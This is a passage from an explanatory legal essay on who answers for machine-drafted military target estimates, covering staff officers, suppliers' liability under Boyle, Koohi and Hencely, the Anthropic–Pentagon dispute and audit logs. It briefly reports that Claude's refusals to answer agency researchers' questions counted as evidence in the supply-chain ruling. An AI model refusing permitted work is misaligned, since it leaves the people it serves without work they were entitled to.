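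Signing an order did not by itself decide either man's case. Von Geitner signed what his commander had decided, whereas Woehler signed the kind of order a chief of staff normally issued on his own initiative.

The tribunal was more lenient about omissions. The commentary in *Law Reports Vol 12* concludes that, under the tribunal's reasoning, a chief of staff is not guilty of a war crime merely for failing to keep his commander informed, because that duty came from German military law, not international law. By the same reasoning, an officer who did not pass on something like the 2019 note about the Minab school would have breached his duty to his own army but would not have committed a war crime.

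These precedents apply only loosely to machine-drafted estimates. The orders in the Nuremberg cases were criminal on their face, while an estimate that calls a building a depot makes a factual claim. An officer who believes that claim does not join a criminal plan by forwarding the estimate. But a court would probably still ask what the officer had contributed to it.

### Knowledge, purpose and the unwitting commander

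Modern courts treat a person who helps someone commit a war crime as an accessory. The Yugoslav tribunal required that the help have a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper know he was assisting it. Its appeals judges disagreed about whether this was enough. In 2013 they acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, because the aid he gave Bosnian Serb forces was not specifically directed towards their crimes. A year later a different panel ruled that specific direction was not required.

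The Rome Statute requires more for accessory liability. Its main provision on accessories covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and most lawyers take this to mean more than knowing that the help will have that effect.

Neither test covers a major who forwards a misdated estimate that he believes is accurate. If the commander honestly believes the building is a depot, there is usually no war crime for the major to assist.

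If the major knows that families are sheltering in the warehouse, deletes the sentence about them from the estimate and lets the commander approve the strike, the Statute's rule on crimes committed through another person could apply to the major, even if the commander is innocent. Prosecutors normally use this rule against superiors, but here the subordinate would have used his unwitting superior to commit the crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the false estimate determined the commander's decision, which would be hard if the commander had other sources.

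### Dereliction and false statements

Military law covers failings that are much more ordinary. In the United States, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes service members who neglect a duty they knew of or reasonably should have known of. The duty can come from a regulation, an order or a headquarters' standing procedure. The prosecutor does not have to show that the attack was unlawful. The maximum penalty is higher if the neglect leads to a death.

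Article 107 covers false official statements and allows up to five years' confinement. The accused must have known that the statement was false and intended to deceive. The major does not violate the article by giving a wrong date that he believes is right, but he does if he signs a line saying that he has read the three cited reports when he knows he hasn't.

### Four ways to forward a draft

The table applies these rules to the major.

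| What he does | War crime? | US military offence? | If it is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the draft unread | No, unless he knows the target is unlawful | Dereliction if he had a duty to review it; a false statement if he certifies that he read it | Disciplinary matter |
| Checks only the conclusion | No, with the same exception | Dereliction if the procedure required him to open the sources | Usually bad practice |
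| Removes the model's caveats | Possibly, if he knew about the families | A false statement if he meant to mislead; perhaps dereliction if he was careless | Bad practice, or harmless editing |
| Does not say that a machine drafted it | No | Only if a binding rule required him to, or he lied when asked | Bad practice |

The major's best defence is that he had no time to read the reports, since a court should not convict a man for failing to do the impossible. But he could have told the commander that nobody had opened them. If he says so, forwarding the draft unread may be proper, because the commander can then decide whether to wait.

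Staff officers who look only briefly at the conclusion of a machine-drafted estimate tend to miss some kinds of flaw. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which one team used Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw half an hour into play, and one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* adds that Donovan, when asked for movement times, produced guesses, which look the same on the page as calculated times.

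Checking the conclusion can also be the better method. If the major ignores the three reports and gets a fresh drone picture of the warehouse, he has tested the claim against independent evidence. His check is poor only if he just asks himself whether the draft sounds right.

**Removing caveats.** Some of a model's caveats are padding, such as advice to verify further that appears at the end of every draft, and an officer can cut these without losing information. Cutting a substantive caveat, such as "one report mentions families sleeping on the site", is the most serious of the four acts because it makes the misleading text the major's own work. The commander, who never saw the caveat, may have a complete defence, and the earlier draft could become the main evidence against the major.

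This gives officers an awkward incentive to leave the machine's text alone, as von Geitner said he had done with his commander's. But honest editing carries little risk, because an officer who accidentally drops a qualification while tightening a paragraph has not lied. Leaving a draft untouched also does not excuse him from a duty to check it.

If a staff officer forwards an estimate without saying that a language model drafted it, the commander may assume that its author read the reports it cites. This silence is rarely an offence, because the officer has made no false statement, but it gives the commander one less reason to ask who read them.

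### Lawyers who filed invented cases

The closest civilian parallel is a lawyer who files citations invented by a machine. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and it produced several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the court had questioned them. LoDuca's position resembles that of a major who signs a draft without checking it.

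*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) is closer to the fourth act. A lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm without telling them how he produced it. They built the brief on it, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute almost relied on them in an order. He made the firms pay about $31,000 and criticised the first lawyer for exposing his colleagues to the risk without warning.

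The comparison with lawyers supports the rule that whoever signs a document answers for checking it, but it fails in other respects. Under an American federal court rule, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, whereas the meaning of a signature on a staff estimate depends on local procedure. Opposing lawyers also have a strong incentive to check a suspicious case and can look it up in a public database before the judge rules, while the people in the warehouse will never see the estimate.

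Proof is also easier in court because a cited case either exists or doesn't. In a staff estimate, a real report with the wrong date can pass for an ordinary slip. The general who disciplines the major may also have set the major's workload, which a judge does not do for a lawyer.

### Rules on labelling and verification

DeLaCerda (2024) drew on law and academia in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* to argue that Air Force writers should disclose their use of generative AI and certify that the generated material is accurate.

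Earlier that year the US Army had told its users that they should verify all output and label any document written wholly or partly with such tools. It sensibly held users responsible for the products and decisions they make with a tool's help, but not inherently responsible for the tool's output. On that basis the major answers for the estimate he sends, though he is not to blame for the model's wrong date.

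More recent guidance concentrates on verification. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* makes all personnel responsible for verifying output from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, before they use it officially, and holds the user accountable for the product. Access on more highly classified networks was only planned when the Marine Corps issued this guidance, so the rule was probably not written with target estimates in mind. Marine Corps University's guidance urges staff to use generative AI to speed up decisions, and the same paragraph says they "bear personal responsibility" for what they produce with it and must verify all of it.

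For public affairs, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) requires staff to verify that official information is fit for release, and NGAUS's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* reports that the National Guard Bureau has since added guidance for its own press staff. No published rule seems to require an officer to certify that he has read the reports behind a machine-drafted target estimate, though classified procedures may.

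The wording of such rules matters in court. A dereliction charge requires a duty, which is much easier to establish from "must verify" than from "should label." Even "verify" is vague, since an officer could take it to mean reading the draft through or opening every source.

Once a model drafts every estimate, labeling an estimate as machine-drafted gives the commander no new information. He would learn more from a line listing which reports a person had opened.

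### What a signature secures

An officer who signs a statement that he has read the cited reports, when he has read none of them, has lied. That is a more serious offence than carelessness and often easier to prove, because the prosecutor doesn't have to argue about how much care was due. Having to sign such a statement should make some officers read more.

Experience in the US Army suggests that many staff officers would simply sign machine-drafted estimates. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College, described officers who routinely certified training and inspections that had not taken place. An earlier Army study had found that company commanders had 256 days a year available for 297 days of mandatory training. Nobody could comply, so some false reporting was very likely, but Wong and Gerras could not say how common it was because they relied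 largely on discussions with officers.

If a headquarters gives two officers an hour to check 40 estimates and requires a signature on each, the officers will sign all 40 but read very little of them.

In those conditions the signature mainly shifts blame from the commander to the officer who signed. The commander can say that the officer assured him the reports had been read, and the officer faces a charge of making a false statement. This excuse is weak if the commander set the pace himself, but stronger for a general two levels up who saw only the signatures.

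Adding a second signature may not help much. Army psychologist Michael Hay, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments with flight crews who used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before deciding. Two officers who sign a model's draft could likewise each assume that the other had opened the reports.

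A better form would ask for facts that an officer can truthfully give under pressure. He would list the reports he had opened, mark the others "not opened" and note any caveat he had removed. The superior who set the deadline would also sign to confirm that it allowed enough time for the checks he required. This would work only if officers could write "not opened" without being punished. If superiors kept returning estimates marked that way and complaining about delay, officers would soon stop marking them.

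## Whether the companies that supply the models share liability

A staff officer can refuse to sign for reports he hasn't opened, but he has to rely on the supplier to retrain a model that keeps misdating them. If families sheltering in a warehouse died because of a misdated report, their relatives might reasonably want to sue the supplier. In the United States they would probably lose, and a prosecutor would be even less likely to convict anyone who works there.

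Relatives would turn to the supplier partly because they cannot sue the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims arising from combat in time of war and claims about decisions that involve official discretion. Judges have used both exclusions to create defences for contractors, although neither exclusion mentions them.

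### The helicopter hatch

The better-known defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out of the helicopter. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

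By five votes to four, the justices held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the feature in dispute. Military design often trades safety against combat effectiveness, and the majority did not want juries to second-guess that choice in suits against the manufacturer. Without the third condition, manufacturers would have an incentive to hide risks, because disclosing them might lose the contract and hiding them would carry no liability.

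Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the government's approval of a design might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who may not have noticed the defect. His objection is stronger for a language model, because even an expert cannot find most of its faults by reading a design document.

### A model whose behaviour nobody specified

A contract for a language model might require it to summarise intelligence reports, cite its sources and run on a classified network. The contract would not specify how the model should work out a date, because the supplier's engineers don't write such instructions. They train the model on text and then test what it does.

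The majority in Boyle gave two examples in which the defence would generally fail. If the government orders stock helicopters by model number, it has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. If it specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction, the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rules. A general-purpose model resembles the stock helicopter, and a contract that asks only for summaries resembles the order for the air conditioner. The supplier in the warehouse case would therefore probably fail the first condition of the defence.

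The supplier could reply that it customised the model for military use rather than selling a stock product. Anthropic, for example, built its Claude Gov models for national security users. But customisation helps the supplier only if the government approved the feature that caused the harm, and a government would not approve a flaw such as a tendency to misdate reports.

A better reply for the supplier would be that the government knew about the fault and kept buying. In a 1993 appeal, Judge Newman's court held that the defence protects a company that sold the government replacement parts with a design defect the government already knew about, because reordering a product with that knowledge is also a decision to accept the defect. If Pentagon testers found that the model misdated one report in fifty and the department renewed the contract, the supplier could make the same argument.

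Whether the model conformed to its specifications could depend on the error rate the contract allows. If every cited date must match its source, the misdated report is a breach and the supplier loses the defence, but if the contract allows errors in 2 per cent of dates, the same model conforms. A supplier therefore has good reason to ask for a stated tolerance. The department would benefit too, because its commanders would know what error rate to expect.

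Almost every supplier warns customers that its model makes mistakes. A court should require a more specific warning if the company's engineers knew that the model was particularly bad at dates in translated intercepts. But this requirement covers only known dangers. A company that never tested the model on translated intercepts has nothing to disclose, so the rule rewards companies for disclosing the flaws they know about but not for testing to find them.

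The defence fits a language model best when the government required the feature that caused the harm. Suppose the department told the supplier to remove a safeguard that stopped the model from drafting a nomination when its sources conflicted. Relatives who argued that the model should have refused to draft it would be challenging the department's own choice, much as Boyle's father challenged a hatch that matched the specifications.

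### The suit over Iran Air Flight 655

The exclusion for combat gives suppliers a second defence. The leading case concerns the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. According to Judge Tashima, who first heard the case, the families of four passengers sued the United States and 12 defence contractors. They claimed that design defects in Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, helped cause the crew's mistake.

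Aegis had recorded the aircraft's climb correctly, but the Navy's inquiry recommended changes to how the displays showed altitude. The families' complaint was therefore fairly similar to a complaint that a language model had the right reports but presented them badly.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed both sets of claims. Judge Reinhardt held that the government was immune even though Congress had not declared war, and even if the military had chosen its target negligently. He gave several reasons for keeping compensation claims out of combat. The fear of being sued could make troops too cautious. War also harms so many innocent people that he saw little sense in compensating only the victims of negligence. He also doubted that many Americans would want to punish servicemen for harming enemy civilians while protecting their own lives.

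As private companies, the contractors had no immunity. Reinhardt ruled for them because, in his view, neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to people the military directs authorised force against. He did not ask whether the Navy had approved the displays or whether the contractors had warned it about them. A supplier that meets none of the conditions in Boyle could therefore still win under Koohi.

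The relatives of the warehouse victims could partly distinguish their case from the airliner's. The airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used, was flying near a combat zone and had not identified itself to the ship as civilian. Families asleep in a shelter had done nothing comparable. But the ruling depends mainly on the commander having directed authorised force at the target, and the commander in the warehouse case did the same.

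The reasons given in Koohi justify protecting troops from lawsuits much more convincingly than they justify protecting companies. An engineer who tests a model in an office is not making decisions under fire, and if the prospect of a lawsuit made her test it more thoroughly, that would not make soldiers hesitate in battle.

A trial court in California nevertheless extended the ruling to American victims in 1993. An American missile had killed six Marines by mistake in the 1991 Gulf War, and their families claimed that it had a manufacturing defect. They lost, even though a missile with a manufacturing defect is not what the government ordered.

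### What Hencely v. Fluor changed

That extension has looked doubtful since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan detonated a suicide vest there, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army blamed Fluor mainly for failing to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently injured when he confronted the bomber, sued the company for negligence. An appeals court blocked his claim under a rule that protected contractors under military command from any such claim arising out of wartime combat activities.

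The justices rejected that rule 6–3 in April 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law did not block the claim, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of. He reasoned that even if the government has an interest in keeping state law away from the battlefield, a claim conflicts with that interest only when it challenges what can fairly count as the military's own conduct or decision. Hencely alleged that Fluor had broken the military's instructions.

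Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that the trial would draw in the military anyway. Fluor had said that it would blame the military for the bombing, so it might demand sensitive documents and question commanders. A model's supplier would probably do the same, arguing that the warehouse commander should have opened the reports. A civilian jury would then judge how he ran his headquarters.

The majority opinion never mentions Koohi, so it is unclear how much of the older ruling survives. A supplier would argue that the relatives are challenging the strike, which was the military's own decision. The relatives would reply that they are challenging the misdated report, which no officer ordered. The supplier probably has the better argument, since the model's error killed people only because a commander decided to use force against them. The Marines' families would have a stronger case today,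 because nobody in the military had decided that the missile should malfunction. Hencely may therefore help injured American soldiers a good deal but do very little for foreign civilians.

Relatives who overcame these defences would still have to persuade a court that the model was defective and that the defect caused the strike. The supplier would argue that the commander's approval was the real cause. Much of the evidence would be classified, and the government can refuse to release state secrets.

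### Who pays under the contract

The contract between the Pentagon and a supplier cannot remove the rights of people who never signed it, but it can determine which of the two bears a loss. Dover and McGovern (2007) list several protections for contractors. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets the government agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits liability for approved anti-terrorism products, but it applies to claims arising from terrorist acts, so it would not cover claims from an American air strike.

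Without specific authority of this kind, a federal agency cannot promise to cover unlimited losses. A software company whose standard contract requires customers to protect it against claims therefore can't rely on that clause with the Pentagon. It is not publicly known whether any supplier of language models has obtained protection under the 1958 statute.

The government can also make a claim against the supplier. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly gave the Pentagon false test results to win the contract could owe three times the government's loss. Most or all of that money would go to the Treasury, and none to the families.

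### What the Anthropic dispute shows about limits on use

Suppliers of language models also publish policies that prohibit certain uses. In theory, a company could prohibit tasks that its model does badly.

Anthropic had little control over how the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) used Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the company's policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If the model had misdated a report in a target estimate, Anthropic might have learned of the error from the press.

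The policy also allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, but neither would have stopped a commander from approving a strike based on a summary Claude had written.

The Defense Department objected to suppliers restricting how it used their models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The next month he told Anthropic that the department had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

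Two courts have since disagreed about labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a statute that it read as not requiring malicious intent.

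Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence behind the appeals ruling included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. That statement is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February, that the company had never objected to particular operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the judges for counting refusals that Anthropic later fixed.

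Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree.

Whatever the outcome, Anthropic is unlikely to win the right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. Even the California court said that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. In practice, the department decides how it will use a model, and a supplier that objects can only decline the contract. This supports the suppliers' case against liability, because the department can hardly blame them for a use that they could neither see nor stop. But it could still blame them for faults in the model, since it did not create those faults and may not have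 known about them.

The dispute might also discourage the warnings that Boyle was designed to encourage. A supplier could worry that if it tells the department its model is unfit for a task, the department will treat the warning as disloyalty. But according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy on AI safety played no part. On that reasoning, a company that reports an error rate without restricting the model's use should be safe, though a cautious executive might not want to take the risk.

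### From Zyklon B to the Rome Statute

Under criminal law, liability depends on whether people at the company knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In the classic case, the Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a poison gas sold for killing lice and other pests. The SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz.

In March 1946, a British military court tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, the firm that supplied Zyklon B to the SS. Since the gas had a legitimate use as a pesticide, the prosecutors had to prove that the men knew what the SS was doing with it. A former employee testified that he had read a travel report in which the owner, Bruno Tesch, described proposing to use the gas on people. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and both were hanged. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician, after the court's legal adviser explained that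 even if he knew how the gas was being used, he would not be guilty if he had no influence over the supply. A junior engineer at an AI company could similarly argue that they had no influence over the supply of a model.

Two years later, an American tribunal acquitted directors of the chemicals company IG Farben who sat on the board of another firm that distributed the gas. It held that large deliveries to concentration camps did not by themselves prove that the directors knew about the killing. An executive who knows only that an army uses his company's model heavily has a much stronger defense, because armies use such models for many lawful tasks.

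Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the rule on accessories, expressly covers "providing the means" for a crime, but only if the supplier acts for the purpose of facilitating it. Read strictly, that requirement could excuse even Tesch, whose purpose was presumably to sell gas. Some lawyers would answer that a supplier who keeps delivering with full knowledge of the killing shows that he intends to help. The point is unsettled. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so the company itself could not be a defendant there.

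National courts may set a lower standard of intent than the Rome Statute. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat as an accessory to war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical for making mustard gas. Prosecutors did not have to show that he wanted anyone to be gassed. US federal law is closer to the Rome Statute, since an accomplice must intend to help the crime succeed.

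None of these rules makes the supplier liable in the warehouse case, even if the company, unlike the commander, was careless. If the commander made an honest mistake, there was probably no war crime to assist. For the same reason, the rules don't make a major liable for forwarding the misdated estimate in good faith.

The risk to a supplier is greater when the users act criminally. Suppose officers are using the model to nominate targets they know are houses, and one of them sends the company's support team the drafts with a complaint. If an executive reads the complaint, understands it and keeps providing the service, his position is much like Tesch's. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's test of knowledge, he could be guilty if the service had a substantial effect on the crimes. At the International Criminal Court, his lawyers would argue that his purpose was only to keep a customer, not to assist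 the crimes.

### Whether suppliers should pay more often

The case for wider civil liability is that suppliers understand their models' faults better than anyone else and can often fix them with little work. Anthropic made a similar argument in January 2026, when Amodei told the Pentagon in an email that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". For example, an officer might need 40 minutes to check the 120 dates in a list of 40 estimates against the original reports. If 50 headquarters each did this once a day, they would spend about 33 hours a day on it, whereas a supplier could build the check into its software once.

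The strongest argument against supplier liability is that states hold the data and choose how to use the models. Palantir made a version of this argument after the Minab strike, when it said it was not responsible for the underlying records. Testing at an AI company would not have corrected the school's entry in a government database. The state also decides how many officers check the drafts and how long they have to do it, and it can keep all of this from the supplier.

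Open-ended liability could also drive suppliers away. A single mistaken strike can kill more than a hundred people, and few companies would accept that risk for a modest contract. The majority in Boyle expected that contractors facing liability for government designs would refuse the work or raise their prices, which taxpayers would ultimately pay. After the Hencely decision, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their approach to risk and their pricing.

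A higher price can sometimes be useful, however. If a supplier's costs depended on how often its model caused harm, an unreliable model would become more expensive than a reliable one, and the department would have a reason to notice the difference. The government could also keep its suppliers by agreeing to cover losses above a fixed amount. The families would then have someone to sue, and the company would still lose money when its model failed. The Pentagon also seems willing to risk losing suppliers when doing so suits it, since it excluded Anthropic over a contract term.

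A sensible compromise would make suppliers liable for faults in the model that they concealed or that ordinary testing would have revealed, and leave the state to pay for stale data, rushed checks and the choice of target. In the warehouse case, the supplier would pay if it knew that its model misdated translated reports and told nobody, but not if the wrong date was already in the database. American law does not clearly impose this rule, because Koohi may protect the supplier even when it hid the fault. Congress could change that by statute without exposing soldiers to lawsuits.

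## Records of machine advice and what an investigation needs from them

An investigator deciding whether the supplier should pay for the misdated report has to know whether the model or the database introduced the wrong date. He can find out only if somebody kept the report, the draft and the request that produced it. The case against the commander or his staff may depend on the same records. Military Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March 2026 whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target. An official with a full record of what the software had done could probably have answered within a day.

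An audit log is such a record. It stores what went into a system, what came out and what its users did with it.

### What the log has to contain

After a mistaken strike, an investigator must establish what information reached the commander, what else he could have learned in the time he had, and what he did with the information. An officer may have cut or reworded the model's output before the commander saw it, so the investigator needs the original output, the edits and the page on the commander's screen. To establish what else the commander could have learned, the investigator needs the documents that the software retrieved, with their dates, and a list of the databases it searched. Establishing what he did with the information requires a record of his decision, how long he had the page open and which reports he opened.

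The table shows a minimum log for one version of the warehouse case, in which the report of an ammunition delivery is 14 months old.

| Field | Entry for the warehouse | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 01:12: a captain types "Draft the nomination for the depot on the east road" | Did the request assume the conclusion? |
| Sources | One database; three reports, dated 14 months, six weeks and nine days earlier | Was the correct date available? Where did nobody look? |
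| Model | Version number, standing instructions and settings | Had anyone tested this version on this task? |
| Full output | "Ammunition delivered last week"; "one report mentions families sleeping on the site" | Did the model introduce the error? Did it include a warning? |
| Staff edits | 01:20: a major deletes the sentence about families without opening any report | Who changed the draft, and what had he looked at? |
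| Commander's screen | One page: a depot, three citations, four expected deaths | What did the commander see? |
| Viewing | Page open for 70 seconds; no reports opened | Did he have time to read it? Did he check the sources? |
| Decision | 01:41: approval under the commander's login, with no comment | Who approved the strike, and on which draft? |

In this version, the stored report has the right date and the model's output has the wrong one, so the model introduced the error. If the stored report had also put the delivery in the previous week, the investigator would look for whoever entered that date. The log also shows that the major cut the sentence about families before the commander saw the page, but it doesn't show whether he meant to mislead anyone or was just shortening the text.

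The unlinked 2019 note about the Minab school shows why the log should list the databases searched. A log of only the retrieved documents would have contained an old entry and no sign of the newer note. The dates matter too, since The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old.

A headquarters should also keep logs of the nominations it rejected and the strikes that went well. The times on all 40 approvals would show how quickly they were made that night. Complete logs would also let the army check a random sample for errors. Steve Feldstein asked at the September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The logs would take little storage. If an entry with its sources and a screen image takes up five megabytes, the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran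 war would need 65 gigabytes, less than many phones hold.

### What investigators cannot reconstruct

To test whether a model repeats a mistake, an investigator needs the exact request, the standing instructions and the documents in their original order. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that small changes in a statistical system's input can produce very different outputs. Even with identical input, the answer may differ from run to run. Turning off the model's built-in randomness doesn't always prevent this, because tiny rounding differences between computers, or between busy and quiet periods on the same computer, can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

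Repeating the request many times is more useful than repeating it once. If the model misdates the report in 30 of 100 runs, it is clearly prone to this mistake. However, 100 correct runs would not rule the mistake out, because a model that misdates the report in one run out of 50 on average still has a 13 per cent chance of getting all 100 right. Investigators need the log as evidence of what happened on the night.

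Reruns also require the same version of the model. Suppliers update their models, sometimes without changing the name, and retire old versions. The Pentagon no longer officially uses Claude, so if Claude processed anything about the Minab school, investigators can test that version only if the department or Anthropic kept a copy. A contract could require the supplier to preserve every version a headquarters has used for targeting.

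A log records what the model wrote but not why, and the model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Investigators can learn something about the cause by changing one part of the request at a time and comparing the answers. For example, they could replace "depot" with "building" in the captain's request and run each version 100 times. If the model calls the warehouse a depot in 90 runs with the first wording and 40 with the second, the captain's choice of word probably affects the answer. This would be evidence of the model's tendencies, but it would not prove what caused the answer that night.

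Finally, somebody could alter the log. Engineers can make this easy to detect by giving each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who later changes an entry has to recalculate every code after it, and a copy of the codes held outside the headquarters would reveal the change. The Pentagon has had trouble with simpler controls. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports that auditors found no effective process for monitoring who used Advana, the department's main data platform. Officials had granted access to 26 of its 29 privileged users without accurate and complete request forms. These findings are about Advana, not Maven, but a court would want better proof than such controls provide that nobody had tampered with a log.

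### Duties to investigate and to keep records

Under the Geneva Conventions, states must search for people suspected of grave breaches and either try them or hand them over for trial. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must also investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. These rules do not specify what records an army must keep for these investigations.

US policy requires reports of any incident that a commander or other responsible official decides, on credible information, may involve a violation of the law of war. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2024 that Africa Command was using an outdated definition of such incidents and might not learn of every allegation. Machine advice can make violations even harder to identify. A strike on a shelter that everyone took for a depot looks like an honest mistake, and the only evidence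 of something worse may be in the log of the model's advice. Someone should therefore read the log before deciding whether to investigate.

The Pentagon's principle that AI should be traceable requires personnel to understand the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The Political Declaration, as West quotes it, has a similar measure about how states develop military AI. A supplier could meet both with excellent engineering files even if the headquarters kept no records of the night of the strike.

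The Federal Records Act comes closer, because it requires US agencies to document their decisions adequately and lets officials destroy records only under an approved schedule. The estimate behind a strike almost certainly counts as a record. The captain's request and the major's deleted sentence are less certain to count, because an agency may treat them as working papers and schedule them for early destruction.

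The most detailed comparable rules are civilian ones in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. When the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, such systems will have to record events automatically, and suppliers and users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs will also have to include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

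European police will have to record who checked a face match, but no published rule seems to require armies to do the same for targets. Armies would also need to keep such records for longer than six months. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still had not published its findings, and war crimes trials can begin decades after the events.

### The inspector general's review

Logs are of little use unless someone has the time and authority to read them. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and investigate it better, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. Its inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) found that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline.

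Two of the gaps bear on machine advice. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not issued a standard list of questions or information sources for assessors of harm to consider. Without one, an assessor might never ask for the log. The Joint Staff had also not standardised how certain an officer must be about a target before attacking it, so one command might accept "probable depot" when another would not. It disputed the second finding but, according to DoD OIG, supplied no further evidence.

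The Army had also been building a shared database of civilian harm, which it later stopped funding. The review's summary describes the database as on track for first use in October 2025, but an appendix reports that users who tested it found it unusable. The Army may have abandoned something that did not yet work. Still, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the department to run, needed the database for three of its nine statutory purposes. The Intercept (2026) reports that in May the top US commander in the Iran war said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

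The centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to an unreleased report on its work that Turse (2026) describes in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Officials told him that the remaining staff could not investigate the Minab strike. The centre has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant needs its own log because it could misdate a report as easily as the model that drafted the estimate.

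The inspector general finished gathering evidence five months before the Iran war, so the review covers the department's capacity before the war, not its performance during it. Officials refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress, though one official said the tool's data were wrong. Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office under its new head, and a former chief of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that the review was a "whitewash".

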